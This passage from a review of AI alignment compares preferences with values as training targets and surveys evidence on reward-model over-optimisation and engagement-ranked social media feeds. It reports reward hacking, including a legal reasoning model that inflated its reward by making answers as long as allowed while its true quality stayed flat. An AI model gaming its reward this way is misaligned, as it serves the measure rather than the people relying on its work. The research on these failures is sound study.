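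RLHF already combines many raters' choices, in a way that other researchers have shown is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, the Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer an answer that includes a joke, while the other 20 belong to the group it mocks and find it demeaning. After training, the chatbot may include the joke almost every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among the people most directly affected, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The second rule would let a single person block an answer, so it needs a test of which objections are reasonable.

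How developers word their questions to users also matters. If they asked whether users would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories, most might say yes, but that wouldn't show whether the chatbot should be allowed to generate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that it would be hopeless to build one system to serve the combined preferences of humanity, because the calculation would be intractable and no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. The paper instead proposes many systems, each following norms negotiated by the people it affects. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules get their authority from fair agreement among those who live under them. People who will never agree on how to compare everyone's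 interests may still agree on a minimum standard of safety. Where they can't agree, developers could work out what they would accept under fair conditions. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could run its own.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, share the objections to preferences but distrust negotiation, because people with bad values may agree on bad norms. Where bribery is normal, for example, the parties might agree on an assistant that helps arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose minimum standards that negotiation cannot weaken. Under their proposal, an AI system should pursue competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and developers should check it against outside measures, such as forecasting scores, instead of raters' approval.

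A fixed floor would rule out the bribes, but it still needs a justification. Kazeev and Phan describe it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, which is very close to an informed preference.

### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to learn thick models of value, which represent people's values together with their reasons and social setting. They propose constraints on what counts as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as grammar constrains how sentences are formed but not what people say. A model might count something as a value only if a person considers it part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as getting rich. It might also require evidence that a community follows a norm, or that a new value corrects an error in an old one.

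The paper's main example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord, one of its authors, and other researchers. A language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked them what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. A preference survey would instead ask whether ChatGPT should recommend having the baby, and a request for written principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life". Some people who at first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

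Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph and used it to identify the values participants considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

This shows that people can take part in such a process and accept the outcome. The method does not include training a chatbot on the winning values, and Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent. Other researchers have built agents that learn norms by looking for group behaviour that individual desires can't explain. But Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

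In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation. These figures probably overstate how far preferences dominate the field, because the reviewers found the papers by following citations from four influential works on training with human feedback. The reviewers classed 66% of the papers as treating values thinly and only 3% as treating them thickly, but they agreed with each other on that question only 53% of the time.

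Smart and colleagues want developers to draw on anthropology, which studies values as people practise them in particular cultures and situations. For example, a system based on this approach would learn what respect for elders involves in one community instead of a general score for respectfulness. They haven't built such a system or offered a method for training one.

### What a defender of preferences can reply

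The graduate's case shows that one number cannot represent all her preferences, but she still has preferences. She prefers the improved A to A, and has no preference between B and either version of A. A defender of preferences as a target can therefore drop completeness and keep the rest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* does this by reformulating Russell's assistance game with several utilities instead of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend similar tools, so on this point they are correcting the mathematics of preferences more than rejecting preferences as a target.

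A defender of preferences can also include values in the description of outcomes. The man in the restaurant would then rank "a meal for which nobody killed an animal" above "a meal for which somebody did", and that ranking covers the beef from the tank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utilities over whole histories can capture things like keeping a promise, which are hard to capture with a sum of separate rewards for each moment. Edelman and colleagues also grant that preferences can model norms and roles.

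The critics answer that this flexibility worsens the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring wants from behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function over whole histories can assign one to exactly that sequence and zero to everything else, which fits perfectly but doesn't help predict the next purchase. Developers can narrow the possibilities by asking for more comparisons, such as whether the man would eat beef from a cow that had died of old age. But to think of that question, they must already suspect that he cares about killing. The defender is right that preferences can represent values, but a system would still need some idea of people's values to learn the right preferences.

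The other reply is that agreement itself depends on preferences. People negotiate over norms because they want different things, and they accept a norm because they prefer it to having no agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that the copyright veto might be a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. Working out what people would agree to also requires knowing a good deal about their preferences. Wang adds that preference data has a democratic advantage, because it is abundant and the alternatives tend to rely more on experts.

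Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept most of this, since they regard preferences as useful evidence of people's values. But they think a norm is binding because the affected people could agree to it on fair terms, rather than because it satisfies the most preferences in total. The two tests often lead to the same norm. If a student asks for exam answers, a defender of informed preferences can say that the student would rather learn on reflection, and that classmates and employers would rather the exam were honest. The tests are more likely to give different results when a student is working through an old exam alone, for fun, and really does just want the answers. No one else is affected, so a tutor that still refuses needs a reason to put its role ahead of what the student wants.

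## Whether a better signal can close the gap

A company could accept much of this criticism and keep its method. If watch time doesn't capture the woman's regret, its engineers could survey her the next morning and train the ranker on her answers. How much this would help depends on what was wrong with watch time, because better measurement reduces only some faults.

### Selecting on a noisy score

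*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces Goodhart's law to a remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Making a measure a target sometimes only makes it less useful, although the law's usual wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, suggests that it becomes useless.

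Suppose the values of videos to a viewer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The platform can't see these values. It sees a score for each video, which is the value plus an independent error, also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that covers this case:

expected value = score × variance of values / (variance of values + variance of errors)

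Here the expected value is half the score. If the platform shows only the highest-scoring videos, it gets these results:

| Videos shown | Average score | Average value | Correlation of score and value among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.22 |

The shortfall between score and value grows from 1.9 to 2.8 as the platform selects more strictly, and the score doesn't reliably show which of the top videos are better. Viewers still gain from the stricter selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign. If all errors were like this, better measurement would be the right fix. Cutting the variance of the error to a quarter would raise the value of the top 1% from 1.9 to 2.4.

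### When a higher score means lower value

Now suppose that one video in a thousand also has a misleading thumbnail, which adds 10 to its score. The top 1% are still worth 1.7 on average, but the top 0.1% are almost all misleading and are worth no more than videos picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution). If they are common enough compared with very good videos, the highest scores mostly reflect errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which the largest errors go with the lowest values. This could happen if people with nothing worth watching put the most work into their thumbnails. Selecting more strictly then pushes value towards its minimum.

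A score can also be exact and still leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies systems whose objective covers only some of the things people want, when all of them compete for limited resources. In its example, the designers of a recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on people's attention and screen space. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

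The figures below are invented. They start from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the two attributes in each pair stay equal to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

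At the start, this is a good objective. Revenue and engagement quality are scarce, and raising them takes little away from anything else, so total value climbs to 20, the highest it can be. After that, each further gain on the objective lowers total value. Gaining the last 0.14 points on the objective means losing 2 points of diversity and well-being. More accurate data on revenue and engagement quality wouldn't help, since the system already measures both perfectly.

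Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, it will have driven every attribute omitted from the objective to its minimum. In the table the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. They also give conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or bad state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

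One proposed remedy is a system that leaves the omitted attributes as they are, though this is hard to build when nobody has a full list of them. Another is for people to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough for people to react. In the example, people would need to step in when total value reached 20, and someone would have to monitor all four attributes to know when that happened.

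### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in chatbots. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

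One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grew, the large model's score rose and then fell, following the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Independent normal errors can't make the true score fall, so the reward models must have had some other fault. More comparisons raised the peak. In this setup, penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point had the same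 effect as stopping the training early.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods well. Such training can make answers longer, but correcting for length did not solve the problem.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The more answers a reward model compares, the more likely it is that the winning answer was chosen because the model overrated it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the true score changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so a developer has only one turning point to find. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune,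 finds it but needs true scores for a sample of answers.

Collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole procedure four times, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest chatbot's answers. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation to revise the objective. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

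There is also a limit to what more data can buy. In the model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain in true reward is at most about

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is how far the chatbot may diverge from its starting point, p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. Because of the logarithm, a developer with 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000) would need a trillion to double the maximum gain. Doubling M justifies raising K by only about 0.7. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable score closely followed the predicted square root of the logarithm, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

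Sometimes there is no real gain, even early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Training had pushed the features to their maximum, which here meant making answers as long as the length limit allowed.

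*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that pursuing a fixed objective becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. It gives conditions under which a very capable system pursuing such an objective will cause a catastrophe, although a system acting at random would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes. Similarly, in the table above, the trouble came from pursuing a decent objective for too long.

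Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues all use a larger reward model as the standard for a good answer. Their experiments therefore show how far a chatbot can drift from the answers that model scores highly, but they can't show whether those answers are good for anyone. A developer could avoid over-optimisation completely and still have a chatbot that gives people pleasant but bad advice.

### Finding what people love without measuring it

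*The Fault in Our Recommendations* offers the most hopeful result, which is that mixing popular and niche items can help users even without any measure of value. In its model, a feed has two slots. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a few. If 1% of people love them, they are worth 99 to each of those people, which makes the overall average zero. On each visit, a person takes the best item offered or leaves.

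When the niche audience is small enough, the way to get the most engagement is to fill both slots with popular items for ever. The alternative policy puts a niche item in one slot on the first visit. About 91% of the people who dislike niche items ignore it, and the platform goes straight back to showing them popular ones. Those who love it keep getting it. The cost depends on how much the platform cares about later visits, which a discount factor measures:

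| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

At 0.99, the platform loses about one visit in 800 that would have ended in a choice, and value to users rises by half. Its engineers only have to observe what people choose and experiment a little.

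However, nearly all of this average gain goes to the few people who love niche items. The model also assumes that people always choose what is worth most to them, so it covers the reader who has never heard of a novelist they would love, but not the woman who watches until one in the morning and regrets it. Her choices would be as misleading for this policy as for any other. The paper leaves inconsistent preferences to future work.

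### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube has changed its main signal more than once. Its recommendations used to favour videos that attracted clicks, and creators responded with suggestive thumbnails and misleading titles. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube announced that it would favour videos that led to longer viewing sessions instead. It reasoned that if people were watching more, they were happier with what they found.

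According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a later company account, views fell by 20% immediately after the change, while time spent watching rose. The change addressed cases where someone clicks on what looks like footage of a tennis match and finds a person talking about it in a bedroom. Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure, some by making their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, and others by making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither approach would work.

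The later account also concedes that watch time has its own flaw. Its author describes staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe, an evening much like the woman's. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so a model trained on the ratings predicts how the rest would have answered. Engineers hold back some of the ratings from training to check its predictions.

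This is an improvement, because a viewer can now mark down a video they watched to the end. But each survey rating covers only one video. The woman might give five stars to each of the twenty she watched and still wish she had gone to bed after the third.

High ratings raised a different problem because, according to YouTube's account, someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, the company therefore lets other people's judgement overrule viewers' satisfaction. Human evaluators, with doctors and other experts for some topics, rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, and a model extends their ratings to the whole site. This introduces a standard that some viewers would reject, rather than a better measure of what viewers want. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations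 from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

Demoting tabloid-style videos was also good for business, but only after a delay. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. A company that ran only a two-week test would have dropped the change.

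YouTube now avoids naming any one target. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director there, said, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value." YouTube says it aims for long-term value to the user, which it judges by whether people come back and feel that they got value from the site. It weights each signal differently depending on the person, the moment and the device. Beaupré offered no data on how well this works. Almost everything known about the results of these changes comes from the company, and outsiders can't check whether the surveys have reduced regret.

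### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In 2018 Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" the objective of its feed, giving more weight to signs that people were responding to one another, such as comments. The company kept some users on the old ranking for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on leaked internal documents, report that the change raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users who had gone six months without it.

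So the new signal led to little measurable improvement in the outcomes that might have justified it, and it did not weaken the link between engagement and low-quality posts. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by Facebook's own scoring system. Other leaked analyses found the same of highly engaging posts about politics and health. In 2021 Facebook partly reversed the policy by no longer promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

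Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Unlike asking whether they liked a post, this lets people report that something grips them and shouldn't. A 2020 analysis found that among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, "bad for the world" answers were more common than average and "good for the world" answers were less common. Similarly, in the worked example with misleading thumbnails, the worst errors are at the very top.

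According to the internal documents, Facebook asked the question to support models that would demote such posts. Former employees say Facebook picked this wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note more generally that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. If Facebook did that, the answers are weaker evidence of what users independently wanted.

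Two other tests had clearer results. In 2020 Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In a longer experiment, Facebook removed many of the quality terms from some users' rankings, including those that penalized clickbait. These users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years.

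### How much surveys and other signals add

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a day-long workshop with 18 people, mostly from large platforms, and on the public evidence they could find for the claims made there. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts. Most platforms also put weight on quality scores that don't depend on the viewer, and participants generally believed that many of these scores help keep users in the long run. Approval from people who usually disagree with each other is another useful signal. Facebook found in 2020 that comments which drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality.

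Surveys have an advantage over buttons because platforms can send them to a random sample of users. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of people use controls such as "see less like this". But survey answers depend on the wording. For example, people may say that a post doesn't anger them but still expect it to anger others. Participants also said it was hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. One of YouTube's surveys dealt with this by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

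The greater difficulty is that nearly all the survey answers a ranker uses are predicted. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. In the worked example, where the correlation was 0.71, the top 1% were worth 1.9 standard deviations more than average. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth only about 0.5 more. A signal this weak can still be useful because small gains add up over billions of posts, but the prediction is far less informative than the survey itself.

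Well-being is harder still to influence. Even large changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Feeds may have little effect on how people's lives go. But a typical experiment would miss effects that take years, fall on a small group, or work through other people's feeds. Narrower goals are easier to meet. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it very hard to raise their general well-being.

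Newer tests suggest that reported satisfaction and engagement can rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (January 2026) reports that training a short-video ranker on questionnaire answers raised satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day trial. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrected for bias in the satisfaction labels that such a system learns from and found further small gains, also over seven days.

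These results make it easier for a company to adopt surveys, since doing so needn't reduce viewing. They are weaker evidence that viewers are better off. A week is too short to detect the kind of delayed effect that YouTube and Facebook saw. Both papers also list watch time among their measures of user satisfaction, so if the ranker had only made it harder for people to stop watching, that would have counted as an improvement.

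## Whether people value what engagement-ranked feeds show them

YouTube and Facebook each compared versions of their own feed and chose which questions to ask. Outside researchers can now do similar work without a company's help. They use browser extensions to copy a feed, or change it before it reaches the screen, and then ask users what they think of it.

### What Twitter's ranker added

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in each participant's engagement-ranked feed and, at the same time, the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participants were 806 American Twitter users. The browser extension that collected the ranked tweets covered the page so that nobody read them early. Participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see tweets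 like it on Twitter.

The chronological tweets are a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in any order, but if the ranked tweets are angrier than the chronological ones, the choice of accounts doesn't fully explain the anger. The figures below are differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, and a positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

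| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the averages of two normal distributions differ by 0.06 standard deviations, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one 52% of the time. If they differ by 0.47, this happens 63% of the time. So the ranker showed people clearly angrier tweets (0.47), but hardly affected whether they wanted the tweets they saw (0.06).

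The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents (both by 0.24), and readers felt worse about the other side afterwards (by 0.17). The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers partly by whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If people's choices are the measure of their welfare, ranking left them better off. But users surveyed in the audit only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they preferred the chronological ones when the tweets were political. The audit therefore doesn't show that people dislike engagement-ranked tweets in general. Its case against ranking rests mainly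 on the political tweets, where the ranked ones were also angrier.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed would have shown people less anger and hostility than Twitter's. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents.

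Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side. The small pool of tweets may also have contributed to the side effect. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the pool, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

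The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they judged every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Ranking also influences whom people follow over the years, so it affected the chronological feed too. The audit's figures may not hold for the current feed, because in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted only ten kinds of engagement, far fewer than X's ranker does now.

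### Recommending what people would ideally read

The audit asked people what they wanted to see, which may differ from what they wish they wanted. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a separate recommender for each. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used the answers to train models that predicted both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles.

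The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Some were recommended the article that the model of actual preferences predicted they would most want to read, some the article chosen by the model of ideal preferences, and some a random article. Each person could accept the recommendation or take a random article from a set of ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, and rated it on seven-point scales. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles.

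| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other model was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. People enjoyed articles like the scandal story more, but felt better off after reading articles like the finance tips. A hedonist and someone who trusts considered judgements could therefore choose different recommenders based on the same results.

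The results are encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to learn from more than clicks. People shown their ideal articles were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service and more likely to believe the company had their interests at heart. They also said they were slightly more interested in returning, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' assumption that people come back to what benefits them, though they were only predicting their own behavior. A company that sells advertising might care more about losing almost a quarter of its clicks than about these gains.

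It is less clear that the ideal articles did people any good. Someone who believes finance articles are good for them will probably say both that they would ideally read more of them and that they feel better off after reading one. Both answers may come from that belief, and nobody checked whether the tips improved anyone's finances. The average rating for feeling better off was still just below the middle of the scale. Each person read only one article, so the experiment can't show whether people would tire of a feed of such articles.

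### Letting users design a feed

Another approach is to ask people to design the feed, as Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) did with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. In an earlier survey, participants had scrolled through eight news posts for a minute, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they would want in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with such posts more.

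Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had engaged with a kind of low-quality post after giving it one coin or none. This criterion was easy to meet, since an even split would give each post 1.25 coins. Because everyone interviewed had met it, the interviews can't show how common the conflict is among young adults.

In the interviews, each of the 20 participants built a feed from 15 posts for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Most put accurate and balanced posts near the top. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were, and they generally found their own feeds more satisfying. Four participants built something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a social media company would, and the other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources to trust.

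Unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit, these feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. One reason may be that Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the young adults decided what would be good for somebody else. People may recommend opposing views to a stranger more readily than they read them. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer their own designs to a feed personalised for them.

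In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people each write a short description of a feed they would like. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The other half wrote a second description, with a list of similar points to consider. A language model turned each description into a feed of real posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared the feeds.

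Of the people the model interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% had no preference. The list of points made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. One person had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports they wanted, they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. A ranker would have learned little from that person's choices on a screen full of soccer.

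An earlier version of the interview, tested on 102 people, had no such advantage. Forty percent preferred the interview feed and 38% the one based on their first description, and reactions were stronger in both directions. Popowski and colleagues then changed the interviewer's instructions to avoid overly narrow requests, and let people say how much each preference mattered. Even in the larger study, some people complained that the interview feed was repetitive, which can happen when people describe what they want so exactly that few posts match it.

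The interviews may also have changed what people wanted. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Interviewed participants rated both of their feeds lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because the questions had made them more demanding. These results fit Infante and colleagues' doubt that each person already has a complete set of preferences. They also make it harder to say that the interviews merely discovered what people wanted, though they don't mean the resulting feeds were worse.

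Neither study compared its feeds with what X or Instagram would have shown the same people. The studies show that people can say useful things about a feed when asked good questions, but they don't show that a feed built from the answers would be better than a commercial one. Participants also judged the feeds within a single session, which is too short to tell whether they would still like the feeds a month later.

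### When less hostile feeds make for a worse experience

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed people's real feeds for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Their extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used a desktop computer. About 2,700 people kept the platforms' usual rankings. The rest each got one of five new ones:

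- Posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning moved up.
- The same posts moved up, and insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups moved down.
- Posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position, replaced other political posts.
- Political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value replaced other political posts.
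- News from 95 credible outlets of varied politics appeared among the usual posts.

On average, these rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. People also rated their feelings towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points, as they became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change is equivalent to about two and a half years' growth.

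Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. Reported experience, measured with four questions about the previous two weeks, worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Well-being did not change detectably. Knowledge of the news didn't either, even among people whose feeds now contained more news.

The evidence that experience worsened is statistically stronger than the evidence that hostility fell. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If these were independent and none had really changed, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result as unlikely as the one for hostility. The results for experience and for time on X passed a stricter test. However, the fall in hostility is similar to the drops of 2.1 and about 1 point that two earlier experiments found on the same scale.

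Society's interests and users' interests can diverge here because much of the benefit of a less hostile reader goes to other people, while the reader sees posts they find less pleasant. A summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that reading more about the other party may be depressing. Some of the new rankings also replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers, and the team had not done the rounds of user testing that a company might.

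Time spent on X also rose, while users' experience across the three platforms got worse. The team doesn't know why. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed that takes longer to give people what they came for can produce this combination, but so could news articles that take longer to read. The team did not report answers about experience separately for each platform, so the people who spent longer on X may not be the ones whose experience got worse.

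Such conflicts may be avoidable. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened experience by 0.068, while moving considerate posts up and insults down reduced hostility by 0.042 without significantly worsening experience. The experiment was too small to show which ranking was best. The result for X also suggests that a platform can sometimes reduce hostility without losing viewing time, so a company can't assume its current ranker offers the best available trade-off.

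The extension didn't affect phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it changed only the participants' own feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people would have a reason to write different posts, and the effects could be larger. The study also excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched people to chronological feeds or reduced reshared posts, found no effect on hostility between parties. The choice of replacement may therefore matter more than removing engagement ranking.

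### Instagram's case for ranking

Legislators most often discuss chronological order as the replacement for engagement ranking, but Instagram says its users like it less. The company's head, Adam Mosseri, told a press briefing in Australia in September 2026 that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply. His explanation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, is that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed. Mosseri was objecting to a rule, still only proposed in late October, that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*.

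Constantin replies that supporters of the rule want less engagement. That is a fair answer to the first figure but not to the second, because if people are less satisfied, the lost engagement can't all be time they are glad to have back. Constantin also argues that Instagram helped create the problem by rewarding brands for posting often. Even if that is true, someone who switches today would still have to scroll past the brands.

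The claim is limited as evidence because it comes from the company, and "as much as 50%" describes the largest drop, not the usual one. People who have relied on ranking for years may also still follow hundreds of accounts they no longer care about, because the ranker hides most of those accounts' posts. Their first chronological feed would be full of these posts. Satisfaction might recover once they had unfollowed a few dozen of the accounts, so it matters how long after the switch Instagram asked.

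The Twitter audit doesn't contradict Mosseri either. Its users rated ranked tweets slightly higher overall, and they rated them one at a time. Ten posts from the same clothing shop might each be acceptable but together make a bad feed, much like McNee and colleagues' list of ten books by one author.

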